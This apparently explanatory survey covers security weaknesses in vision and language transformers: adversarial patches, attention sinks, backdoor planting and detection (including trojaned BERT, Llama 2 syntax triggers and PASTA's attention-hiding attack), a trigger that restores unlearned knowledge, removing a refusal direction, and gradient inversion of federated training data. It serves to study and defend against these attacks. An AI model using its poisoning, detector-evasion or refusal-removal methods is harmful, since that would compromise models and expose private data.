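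But the limit is easy to get around, because the other scores need not be 0. If they are all −2, a key with a score of 8 receives 99.1% of the attention. This is plausible because Lovisotto and colleagues found that queries and keys tend to form separate clusters. Learned gains can also raise the limit. If the query and key gains both grow to 1.12, it rises to about 10, which is enough for 99% in the original example. Even if the attention weights are kept under control, the attacker still chooses the value that the patch passes on.

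These figures are calculated, not measured on a model under attack. Wang and colleagues chose query-key normalisation for ViT-5 mainly to keep training stable, and they report that the language models Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also use it. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same model under patch attack with and without the normalisation.

The closest real test is Gu and colleagues' Smoothed Attention, a defence that divides every score by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. In the example above, T = 2 would reduce the share of attention going to a key with a score of 9.9 from 99% to about 42%. At several temperatures, ViTs became more resistant to patches and lost little accuracy on ordinary images. The improvement was tiny for Swin, where a patch could draw less attention to begin with.

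Raising the temperature does not cap the attention a patch can draw, however, so an attacker who can double the score gets back to 99%. Gu and colleagues tested this defence with an attack on the model's output. According to Lovisotto, that kind of attack mostly neglects the attention weights, so the defence may do less well against Attention-Fool. The test supports the view that concentrated attention contributes to the weakness, but the defence offers no guarantee, unlike the certified defences that limit how far a patch can affect the answer.

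### Attention sinks in language models

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across attention sinks while trying to make language models handle very long texts. To save memory, a model can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. This worked until the text became too long for the memory and the model discarded the first few tokens, which made its predictions collapse.

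They measured this by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. With only the latest 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 on a long book. With the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the words themselves hardly mattered. Dropping the first tokens affected some models much less, and Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.1 to 17.9.

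In Llama-2-7B, every layer above the first two gave a large share of attention to the opening token, whichever token that was. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the softmax, which makes attention weights add up to 1. A head that links verbs to their subjects, for example, has nothing useful to attend to when there is no verb, but its attention must still go somewhere. The first token suits this purpose because every later token can attend to it under GPT's mask.

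*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, calls this the "no-op" theory. A head can in effect switch itself off by attending only to a sink whose value is close to zero, because it then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. An adversarial patch can draw attention in the same way, but the attacker chooses a value that does harm. Sinks also appear in BERT, which has no causal mask, on full stops and on the markers that begin and separate sentences.

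Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of giving a model an explicit place for its spare attention. One puts an extra learned token at the start of every training text. The other adds 1 to the softmax's denominator, which lets the weights sum to less than 1. For example, if 100 keys all score −5, the usual softmax gives each of them 1%, while the modified one gives each about 0.4%, or about 40% in total.

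In small models of 160 million parameters, the learned token worked better than the modified softmax, which still left the model relying on several opening tokens. A model trained with the learned token reached a perplexity of 18.0 using only that token and the recent text. An ordinary model reached 18.5 with one opening token and 18.1 with two. The learned token also made the model more dependent on its sink. Without that token, perplexity rose to 1,235, compared with 27.9 for the ordinary model without its first tokens.

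### Registers in vision transformers

Timothée Darcet and colleagues found something similar in image models in 2023. In several large pre-trained ViTs, a few patch tokens had vectors far longer than the rest and drew much of the class token's attention. These patches were mostly in uniform areas such as plain background. Darcet's group concluded that the model was reusing patches of little interest to store information about the whole picture. They added extra learned tokens, now known as registers, and models trained from scratch with them stored this information in the registers instead of the patch tokens.

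*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the long vectors to a handful of MLP units. In OpenCLIP, a public reproduction of CLIP, fewer than ten units in one layer had consistently high activations at the patches with long vectors. Jiang and colleagues added a blank extra token, copied each unit's highest activation to it and set the unit's activation to zero everywhere else. The long vectors moved to the new token without retraining, and OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet was unchanged. When they switched the units off without adding a token, accuracy fell by about 20%. The model therefore needs attention sinks, but they can be in an extra token instead of in the image patches.

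They also tested how much these tokens contain, using DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. A linear classifier given a single token of the following kinds reached these accuracies on ImageNet:

| Token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token | 85.6% |
| Patch with an unusually long vector | 84.5% |
| Patch in the centre of the image | 73.3% |
| Trained register | 83.1% |
| Register added without training | 84.5% |

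The sink in a ViT therefore holds nearly as much information about the picture's subject as the class token does. A language model's first token can't hold anything about the words that follow, because the causal mask stops it from attending to them. Sinks in text and vision look alike in an attention map, but the ones in DINOv2 store information about the image as well as absorbing spare attention.

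Jiang and colleagues found a defensive use for this mechanism. An image patch that becomes a sink loses most of its local content, so they moved the long vectors onto any writing in the picture. They tested this on about 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words added, like the apple labelled "iPod". The words misled CLIP 50.5% of the time before the change and 7.5% afterwards. The method first needs text-recognition software to find the writing, and painting over the writing with a flat colour reduced the rate to 7.6%. The method therefore adds little as a defence, but the result shows that sinks affect what the model takes from an image.

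Registers haven't been shown to stop Attention-Fool, and there is no obvious reason they should. They provide a harmless place for attention to go, but an attacker can still give a patch's key a higher attention score than a register's. Su and colleagues mention work on related "robustness tokens", extra tokens meant to absorb adversarial noise.

### Security weaknesses tied to sinks in text models

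Some language models stop following the instruction and produce unrelated text when their input is very repetitive. This text has sometimes included passages memorised in training. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) explained this behaviour through attention sinks.

In Llama 2, the first attention layer distinguishes the opening token through a side effect of the causal mask. Its heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the opening token can attend only to itself, so the layer's output for that token is different. In the next layer, one or two MLP units respond to that difference by adding very large values to the token's vector, and the token becomes a sink.

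Repeating a token defeats this test because the weighted average of many identical values is the same as a single one. Yona and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions about position encoding, the layer's output for a repeated token approaches its output for that token alone as the run grows. The MLP units then turn the repeated tokens into false sinks.

To prevent this, they fixed the output of one such unit at a normal level for every token except the first. This stopped the failure in their examples and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by −1.8 to +1.0 points across three models. A filter that only detects repetition would be a weaker remedy, because they found other inputs that cause false sinks.

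Yona and colleagues couldn't explain how a false sink leads the model to release memorised text, and repeating some tokens didn't have this effect. The way Llama 2's first layer marks the opening token was also specific to that model, although the others had similar MLP units.

This weakness is unlikely to carry over to ordinary ViTs in the same form. Both architectures use a softmax and an MLP, but the weakness also depends on the one-way mask and on position encodings that affect only queries and keys. A standard ViT has no mask and adds a different position vector to each patch at the start.

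Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) showed that someone who controls this process can plant a hidden trigger that brings the knowledge back, and it traced the weakness to attention sinks. It tested only fixed-position triggers in models with public weights.

Defenders can also use sinks. Su and colleagues describe a method called Surgery, which tracks changes in how each attention head uses the sink while a customer fine-tunes a model. Harmful fine-tuning shifts many heads in the same direction, so the method penalizes that shift during training.

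### Very large activations and resistance to attack

The vectors that produce attention sinks are unusually long because a few of their entries, known as massive activations, are enormous. There are usually fewer than ten, and they can be thousands of times larger than the other entries. They tend to appear in an early layer, persist in the residual stream and disappear near the output. They can produce a sink because they make the token's key match almost any query.

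Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* that these activations also protect a network against small perturbations. They start from an earlier finding, called delayed robustness, that resistance to adversarial examples can begin to rise if training continues long after accuracy on ordinary test images has levelled off. They found that massive activations grew at about the same time as this resistance.

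Their explanation is geometric. An MLP unit that computes max(0, w·x + b) switches on or off where w·x + b = 0. The distance from an activation vector x to that boundary is

|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

The vector (1, −0.7) lies |0.6 − 0.56| = 0.04 from the boundary of a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, so a tiny change can switch the unit. If the first entry grows from 1 to 100, the distance becomes 59.44. A massive activation can push the vector away from many boundaries at once in this way. Between boundaries the network behaves like a linear function, so a small attack has fewer abrupt changes to exploit.

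Fahradyan and colleagues proved that if an activation is large enough, there are no boundaries within a neighbourhood of the input. The proof assumes that the activation dominates the vector in every layer and that no unit's other weights cancel its effect. It covers fully connected networks with residual connections, but not attention or normalisation.

They then tested the idea by setting the largest activations to zero in three trained transformers. As a control, they zeroed the same number of randomly chosen activations. "Unchanged" in the table is the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack, whether right or wrong. "Boundaries" is the number of unit boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of the input.

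| Model | Activations zeroed | Accuracy | Unchanged under attack | Boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny | None | 71.9% | 39.8% | 47.6 |
| | Largest 4 | 59.4% | 21.9% | 62.0 |
| | Random 4 | 71.7% | 38.8% | 47.2 |
| Small GPT | None | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
| | Largest 4 | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| | Random 4 | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| | Largest 6 | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
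| | Random 6 | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

The ViT was trained on CIFAR-10, the small GPT on Shakespeare, and Pythia on a large, general text collection. In all three, removing a few large activations made predictions much easier to change, and the number of nearby boundaries rose as the theory predicts. The ViT's percentages in the first two rows all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 128, so the test set was probably small, but an 18-point drop is unlikely to be chance.

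The random control is weaker than it looks, because zeroing the largest activations also cut the GPT's accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing random ones did not reduce it at all. Damage to any part of a network may make its predictions less confident and so easier to change. A better control would reduce accuracy by the same amount in some other way and then measure the effect of an attack.

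The text results also provide little evidence about attacks that use words. Fahradyan and colleagues perturbed the token embeddings by small continuous amounts, which someone typing a prompt can't do. Perturbing embeddings makes the text attack comparable with the attack on pixels, but it removes one of the main differences between the two domains.

These results need not conflict with Attention-Fool, even though massive activations help to create sinks and concentrated attention makes patches more dangerous. Fahradyan and colleagues tested a different kind of attack. They made faint changes to the whole input, whereas a patch changes one token as much as the attacker likes. Distance from a boundary protects well against faint changes but may give no protection against a patch.

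### What causes massive activations

Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in two networks without attention, a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network with residual connections. The ResNet's activations were the largest, at around 15,000, compared with 6,000 in the small GPT and 2,000 in a small ViT. In both networks without attention, massive activations also appeared together with resistance to attack. If attention were the cause, a CNN should have had far fewer of them, so the cause must be something broader.

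The residual stream is a better candidate. When the group removed the residual connections from a fully connected network, massive activations still formed in the first layer but faded from layer to layer instead of persisting. Transformers inherited residual connections from CNNs like ResNet, so this shared feature is older than the transformer. However, the table of zeroing results doesn't include the ResNet or the fully connected network, so the evidence for a protective effect is much weaker for those two networks.

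Where the activations occur seems to depend on the model's task. They were on the class token in the small ViT, which computes its answer from that token, and on every token in the GPT, which predicts the next token at each position. Fahradyan and colleagues think they occur where each network needs stable predictions. Llama 2 is an exception, because it also makes a prediction at every position but has them on only a few tokens.

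Attention determines whether massive activations become sinks, and the form of the softmax affects this. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that sinks are mathematically necessary in softmax attention, with evidence from tasks where the correct behaviour depends on a trigger. Su and colleagues describe several designs that remove the need for sinks, such as a learned gate that lets a head switch off its output directly.

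Training can also greatly affect how extreme activations become, even when the architecture is unchanged. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, adjusts the step size separately for each weight, which seems to favour the growth of a few extreme entries. Su and colleagues report that a modified version, OrthoAdam, reduced the kurtosis of the activations from 1,657 to 3.1. Kurtosis measures how extreme the outliers are, and a normal distribution has a value of 3. Another group used Muon, a different optimiser, with changes to normalisation and the embeddings to train a language model of 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without extreme activations. Running Fahradyan's attacks on such a model would be a cleaner test of whether massive activations protect a network, because it would not require damaging a trained model to remove them.

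## Hidden triggers in text and image transformers

An adversarial patch is used against a model trained on clean data, whereas a backdoor attacker tampers with the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. The trigger can be as ordinary as the word "entirely". Researchers working on text and on images separately found that such triggers can leave traces in a transformer's attention, and each group used its finding to build a defence.

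### Planting a backdoor

The attacker takes a small share of the training examples, often 1 to 10%, adds the trigger to each and changes its label to a chosen target class. For an image x and a trigger pattern t, the poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where the mask m sets how strongly the trigger shows at each pixel. If m is 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere, the trigger is a pasted patch, as in BadNets, an early attack from 2017. If m is 0.1 everywhere, the trigger is a faint picture blended into the whole image. Some later attacks don't fit this formula. WaNet warps the image slightly, BPP reduces its range of colours, and SSBA hides a different faint pattern in each picture.

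The victim then trains the model f as usual, minimising

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x′), y_target)

where the first sum runs over the clean examples and the second over the poisoned ones. The attacker doesn't need to touch the training code, because the trigger is a simple pattern that predicts the target label and ordinary training rewards the model for using it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, followed this process in a small ResNet. In most cases the network learned the trigger faster than it learned to recognise the objects.

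Hidden-trigger attacks keep the labels on poisoned training images correct, because a careful victim might spot a mountain bike labelled "iPod". The attacker starts with a photograph of an iPod and alters it slightly until a network's internal vector for it is close to the vector for a mountain bike with the trigger pasted on. The altered picture still looks like an iPod and doesn't contain the trigger. But a model trained on such pictures can classify a photograph of a mountain bike as an iPod when the attacker adds the trigger to it.

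Using attention instead of convolution has little effect on whether a standard backdoor can be planted. In *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) poisoned less than 10% of three image datasets and fine-tuned several pre-trained networks on them. The BadNets attack succeeded 96 to 98% of the time on a ViT and 94 to 97% on a ResNet-18. WaNet succeeded at least 99.7% of the time on both.

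### How a trigger word captures attention in BERT

In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors in BERT models that sort reviews into positive and negative. One model correctly classified a glowing film review as positive, but classified the same review as negative when it began with "Entirely". The attacks succeeded 97 to 100% of the time, and accuracy on normal reviews stayed within 0.7 points of clean models' accuracy.

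The researchers then looked for attention heads in which a large share of the tokens gave their highest attention weight to the same token, and sorted these heads by the kind of token that received it. In a backdoored model, adding the trigger often made such a head switch to the trigger, whatever the sentence was about. The table gives the share of models with at least one head that switched, as a range over four review datasets.

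| What the head normally attends to | Backdoored models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly positive or negative words | 74–82% | 5–16% |
| Punctuation and sentence markers | 80–93% | 0–1% |
| Other words | 81–91% | 12–28% |

The clearest difference was in heads that normally attend to punctuation and sentence markers, which often serve as attention sinks in BERT.

To test whether the captured heads caused the errors, Lyu and colleagues blocked everything that passed through them. Accuracy on sentences with the trigger rose substantially, by 22 to 32 points from close to zero, but the models still got roughly two thirds or more of these sentences wrong. Much of the backdoor must therefore work through other parts of the network.

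The group's detector, AttenTD, doesn't need to be given the trigger. It inserts each of 5,486 neutral words into a fixed set of clean sentences and keeps any word that flips at least 90% of the labels. It also builds candidate phrases from the five words that push the model hardest towards the wrong answer. Finally, it inserts each candidate and classifies the model as backdoored if attention heads switch their attention to it. This last step matters because clean models can also have words that flip their answers, such as the universal triggers found in 2019.

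| Detector | Developed for | Accuracy over four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Images | 45–54% |
| ULP | Images | 47–68% |
| Jacobian | Images | 60–73% |
| T-Miner | Text | 54–67% |
| AttenTD | Text | 94–97% |

Neural Cleanse did little better than guessing. It reconstructs a possible trigger by gradually adjusting pixels, but text doesn't allow gradual changes. T-Miner was built for older sequence models.

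AttenTD's own score probably overstates how well it detects triggers. Lyu and colleagues chose their word and phrase triggers from a published list of neutral words, and the detector's search list appears to come from the same collection. A real attacker could use a made-up word that isn't on any list.

### Finding the trigger patch in a ViT

In *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022), Subramanya, Saha and colleagues planted hidden triggers in both ViTs and CNNs. They altered 600 ImageNet pictures for each attack, about 0.05% of the dataset, and used a random 30 × 30 pixel square as the trigger. They computed a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the model's prediction. For transformers, the map combined the attention weights with the gradient of the predicted class's score. For CNNs, which have no attention weights, they used standard gradient-based maps.

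As a defence, they covered the hottest spot with a black square the size of the trigger and classified the picture again. "Overlap" in the table is the area shared by the black square and the trigger, divided by the area the two cover together.

| Model | Overlap | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.04 | 34.8% | 37.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.07 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
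| VGG-16 | 0.19 | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| PatchConv | 0.27 | 38.4% | 14.4% |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 | 61.4% | 16.4% |
| CaiT | 0.66 | 83.9% | 31.0% |

For two squares of equal size, an overlap of 0.47 means one covers about 64% of the other, and an overlap of 0.04 means it covers about 8%. Covering the hottest spot also reduced ViT-Base's accuracy on ordinary images by only 2 points, compared with 10 for ResNet-50.

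The different heat maps could explain part of the gap, but Subramanya and colleagues tried three mapping methods on ResNet-18 and none reduced the attack. The defence also worked on PatchConv, a convolutional network that uses attention only to combine its patches at the end, so attention at that step may be enough to make a trigger easy to locate.

This looks like the attention capture in BERT, but the cause can't be quite the same. Lyu and colleagues trained the whole network on poisoned data, so their attack may have created the unusual attention by changing how the heads distribute it. Subramanya and colleagues froze everything except the final linear classifier, so for any given picture the attention weights in their backdoored ViT were identical to those in the clean one. The ViT must already have been passing information about the odd square to its class token, and the poisoned classifier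 learned to use it.

A later paper from the group, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor Attacks* (Subramanya, 2024), found that ViT was the least robust of the architectures it compared and that ResMLP, which has no attention, was the most robust. This fits the idea that attention helps a small trigger affect the output, but attention isn't necessary, since standard attacks on CNNs almost always succeed.

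Doan and colleagues took another approach that suits ViTs but doesn't use attention maps. They classified each picture several times, randomly removing patches each time. On two of three datasets, a ViT's accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly even with nearly half of the patches gone, while attacks with patch triggers became much less successful. If the trigger fills one patch and each trial drops half of the patches, the trigger has a 50% chance of surviving one trial but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving all ten of ten trials. A picture whose label keeps changing between trials is therefore suspicious. In CNNs, clean accuracy fell much further and the trigger survived better, so clean and triggered pictures were harder to tell apart.

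### Spread-out triggers and prepared attackers

Looking for unusual attention works when the trigger occupies one token, because a patch that receives half of a head's attention stands out among 196. A trigger spread faintly across every patch can escape this check, since the head can detect it while giving each patch about 0.5% of its attention. A defender would also have to cover the whole image to block it.

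Removing patches fails against such triggers for the same reason, so Doan and colleagues added a second test that shuffles the patches. Shuffling makes most objects unrecognisable to a ViT, but a trigger spread over the image usually still works. A label that stays the same after shuffling therefore suggests that the image contains a trigger.

Text models have a similar problem when the trigger is a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) explain that these triggers spread attention over many words, which weakens defences that look for attention concentrated on a single token. They propose comparing attention heads with one another instead, because a trigger is such an easy cue that many heads end up with nearly the same attention pattern. In a Llama 2 model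 with a backdoor triggered by syntax, the 99th percentile of similarity between heads rose from 0.885 on clean inputs to 0.972 on triggered ones, where 1 means identical patterns.

An attacker who expects a defender to inspect attention can also train the model to hide the trigger's effect on it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, optimised a ViT and its trigger together and penalised any difference between the attention maps with and without the trigger. They also varied the trigger's patch during training, and the attack then worked wherever they placed it, with an average success rate of 99.13%. An attacker who can only poison data could not do this, because it requires control of the training process.

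PASTA relies on the observation that a trigger learned in one patch of a ViT often works in neighbouring patches. Liu and colleagues found this effect weaker in CNNs and attribute the difference to self-attention. However, the comparison is uneven because their CNN was a small network for 32 × 32 pictures, while their ViT was a pre-trained model for full-size ones.

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) covers attacks as well as detection. It describes a training loss that steers some attention heads towards the trigger, which lets attacks succeed with less poisoned data. Average attention to punctuation and sentence markers still looked much the same as in clean models. But that average could look normal even if a few heads had changed, so a detector that checks each head might still find them.

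### Defences built for CNNs

Many image defences depend on convolutional networks. BackdoorBench, the largest comparison of backdoor methods, includes three defences (ANP, EP and BNP) that use information from batch-normalisation layers, whereas a standard ViT uses layer normalisation. Other defences remove inactive filters from the last convolutional layer or measure how strongly each convolutional channel can amplify its input.

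Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 combinations of attack and defence on four networks, one of them ViT-B/16. On a small ResNet with 5% poisoned data, most defences weakened the backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Their published analysis of architectures covers only CNNs, but their full results, including those for ViT, are on a public leaderboard. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) cites that leaderboard for the conclusion that these defences are much less effective on ViTs.

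*SoK* (2025), a separate review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, reports that some defences left ViT-B/16 accurate on clean images but reduced attack success only to about 51%. On MNIST's handwritten digits, many defences sharply reduced the ViT's accuracy, while the CNNs' accuracy stayed high. However, one defence brought attack success against ViT-B/16 close to zero on ImageNet.

Adapting a defence can also restore its effect. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that gives the backdoor a decoy path through the network. This path consists of convolutions for CNNs and six transformer blocks for ViTs. Against BadNets, the ViT version reduced attack success to about 1% or less on three sizes of model, with little loss of accuracy.

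The paper attributes this partly to how the backdoor was introduced. The attacker took clean pre-trained ViTs and fine-tuned them on poisoned data, so what the models had learned about ordinary images was separate from the backdoor from the start. Fine-tuning a pre-trained model is common for transformers in both text and vision, so some of the difference between CNNs and ViTs in these comparisons may come from how the models are usually trained and not from attention.

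### Removing a backdoor as a single direction

Karayalçin and colleagues took their main method from research on language models. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. When they removed that direction, the model stopped refusing. Karayalçin's group asked whether a ViT's backdoor also depends on a single direction.

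They took clean images x, made a copy x_t of each with the trigger added, and ran both through the backdoored model. If x^l is the activation vector at layer l and N is the number of pairs, the backdoor direction at that layer is

r^l = (1/N) Σ (x_t^l − x^l)

The picture's content is the same in both copies, so most of it cancels out, leaving the average effect of the trigger. The researchers then chose one layer's direction, r̂, by testing where adding and subtracting it gave the largest improvement over the previous layer.

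To remove the backdoor, they edited every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream, namely the patch embedding and the output matrices of all attention and MLP layers:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

With r̂ scaled to length 1, this subtracts the part of each output that points along r̂. For example, if r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have added (2, 1) to the stream, the part along r̂ has length 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The edited layer instead adds (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r̂. The same edit works on a language model because both architectures add each layer's output to the residual stream.

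The group tested this on ViT-B/16 models from BackdoorBench and averaged the results over the 33 models where the attack originally succeeded at least 90% of the time.

| Dataset | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% |
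| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% |

Most of the remaining 6.7% comes from the blended trigger on CIFAR-100. In one of those models, the edit reduced attack success only from 99.5% to 53.9%. Every other attack fell below 5%. The edited models classified 64.7% of the triggered images correctly, up from 2.1% before the edit. They classified 82.0% of clean images correctly, and some of that gap arises because the trigger distorts the picture.

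The direction could also switch the backdoor on. Adding the vector for all tokens to the activations of clean images made the models assign 93.7% of them to the target class. Subtracting it from the activations of triggered images restored the right label in 53.8% of cases. Together with the weight edit, these results are strong evidence that the direction causes the behaviour.

This transfer worked, and the shared residual stream is a plausible reason. But the group tested only transformers, and many CNNs also have residual connections. Wu and colleagues found that backdoor activity varied more between datasets and attacks in a VGG network, which has no residual connections, than in two CNNs that have them. They suggest residual connections may amplify a backdoor but call the finding preliminary.

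Karayalçin and colleagues present the method as a way of studying backdoors. It isn't yet a practical defence, because computing r̂ requires the trigger, and reconstructing the trigger is the hard part for a defender who has downloaded a suspicious model.

In tests that traced how triggers pass through the network, triggers from WaNet, BPP and SSBA reached the class token in earlier layers than patch triggers did, probably because each image patch contains enough of the distortion to be detected on its own. This may also be why these triggers survive when a defender shuffles the patches.

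The direction also connects backdoors with ordinary adversarial examples. In a CIFAR-100 model with a BPP backdoor, untargeted PGD changes of at most 8/255 caused the model to assign 41% of clean images to the backdoor's target class. Inside the network, those changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the backdoor. PGD had apparently found the planted pattern much as it finds fragile patterns that occur naturally in photographs. With the other six backdoor attacks at the same poisoning rate, fewer than 8% of the images were assigned to the target class.

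### Detecting a backdoor from the weights alone

Karayalçin and colleagues also built a detector that needs neither the trigger nor any images. A backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to one class, so the output of early layers may directly serve as evidence for that class in the final classifier. In a clean model, early layers should provide little direct evidence for any particular class.

The classifier has one vector c_i for each class i. The detector multiplies c_i by the output weights W of the first few layers and counts how many entries exceed a threshold t in absolute value:

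s_i = Σ 1[ |c_iᵀ W| > t ]

It then compares the highest count with the second highest:

Z = (s_top − s_second) / max(σ, t)

where σ is the standard deviation of all the counts except the highest. The detector flags the model if Z is above 3. If the top class had 30 large entries, the next class 6 and σ were 2, then Z would be 12 for any threshold below 2, and the top class would be the suspected target.

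The test takes about a minute per model. It easily caught WaNet and BPP and gave borderline results for SSBA, but it failed on patch triggers such as TrojanNN. It therefore complements the attention-based methods, which find patches but miss faint, spread-out triggers. The results depend on the threshold and the number of layers. WaNet stood out under many settings and SSBA under fewer. A defender would have to choose the settings without knowing which attack to expect. An attacker who controls the whole training process could probably avoid detection by keeping the early weights looking normal.

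## Recovering private training data from shared gradients

The updates that people exchange while training a model together can reveal the training data, just as a model's weights can reveal a planted backdoor.

Researchers call this joint training federated learning. A central server sends the current model to the participants, known as clients. Each client runs the model on its own examples, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and sends back only the gradient. The server averages the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round. In a common variant called FedAvg, each client takes several training steps before sending the total change in its weights. The method appeals to hospitals, law firms and banks, which often can't hand over their records.

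*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained models to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. Sweden's privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient information, and the project got no extension.

The regulator was worried about gradient inversion, which means reconstructing training examples from gradients. The usual attacker is an "honest but curious" server, which follows the rules but studies everything it receives. A malicious server can extract more by also altering the model, but clients may notice.

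### Why a gradient contains the data

A linear layer multiplies a matrix X, which has one token per row, by a weight matrix W to give Y = XW. Each output entry is Y_ij = Σ_k X_ik W_kj, so changing the weight W_kj changes Y_ij in proportion to X_ik. The chain rule adds up these effects over all tokens i:

∂L/∂W_kj = Σ_i X_ik · ∂L/∂Y_ij, or in matrix form ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Y

Suppose the layer processes a single token (2, 1) and the gradient at its output is (3, −1). The weight gradient is then a matrix with rows (6, −2) and (3, −1). Its columns, (6, 3) and (−2, −1), are both multiples of (2, 1), so the server can work out the direction of the private input without having the output gradient. With more tokens, each column is a weighted sum of all the inputs, and the server doesn't have the weights.

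The query, key and value projections are linear layers, so this holds in every transformer, whatever its training data. It also holds for MLPs and convolutions, so attention isn't the source of the leak, but how much leaks depends on the shapes of the matrices. If a CNN's first layer slides 3 × 3 filters over a 224 × 224 colour image, it receives about 50,000 inputs of only 27 numbers each. Sums of so many short vectors can point in any direction, so the directions reveal little. A Base-sized ViT has only 197 tokens of 768 numbers each, so the columns of its gradient span a subspace of at most 197 of the 768 available dimensions, and that subspace depends on the image.

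*Deep Leakage from Gradients*, published by Ligeng Zhu and colleagues in 2019, introduced the first general attack, which doesn't rely on this structure. The server starts with a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and adjusts the pixels until that gradient matches the client's. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) added a preference for smooth images. TAG (2021) adapted the approach to language models and gave more weight to the layers nearest the input. Text was harder to recover because the result has to consist of real words.

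### Solving for an image

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *APRIL*, showed that a transformer can make this search unnecessary. Let Z be the input to the first attention layer, and W_Q, W_K and W_V its projection matrices. The gradient at Z is the sum of what flows back through the three projections:

∂L/∂Z = (∂L/∂Q) W_Qᵀ + (∂L/∂K) W_Kᵀ + (∂L/∂V) W_Vᵀ

Multiplying both sides by Zᵀ from the left turns each Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Q into ∂L/∂W_Q, by the identity above:

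Zᵀ · ∂L/∂Z = (∂L/∂W_Q) W_Qᵀ + (∂L/∂W_K) W_Kᵀ + (∂L/∂W_V) W_Vᵀ

The server has every term on the right, since it sent out the weights and received their gradients. To solve for Z, it also needs ∂L/∂Z, which it gets from the gradient of the learned position embeddings, E_pos. Z is the sum of the patch embeddings and E_pos, so a small change in E_pos changes Z by the same amount, and ∂L/∂E_pos = ∂L/∂Z. The client sends this gradient because E_pos is a trained parameter.

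For a Base-sized ViT, this gives 768² = 589,824 linear equations for 197 × 768 = 151,296 unknowns. The server solves the equations, subtracts the position embeddings and reverses the patch embedding to get the pixels.

The method recovered images almost perfectly when Lu and colleagues tried it on a simplified transformer whose embeddings feed straight into attention. It works on only one image at a time, as *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) also notes. With a batch, the position gradients of all the images add up, and the solution resembles none of them.

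A standard ViT normalises Z before attention, and a residual connection carries Z around the attention layer. The projections therefore don't receive Z itself, and part of the position gradient arrives through the residual connection, so the equations no longer hold. For this design, Lu and colleagues went back to searching and added a term that rewards matching the direction of the position gradient:

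‖∇W′ − ∇W‖² − α · cos(∇E′_pos, ∇E_pos)

The primes mark gradients computed from the server's guess, and α sets the weight of the extra term. The table shows the structural similarity (SSIM, where 1 means identical) between the original and reconstructed images, averaged over 500 images per dataset.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inverting Gradients* | 0.833 | 0.635 | 0.029 |
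| *Deep Leakage from Gradients* | 0.997 | 0.959 | 0.056 |
| TAG | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.062 |
| APRIL | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.099 |

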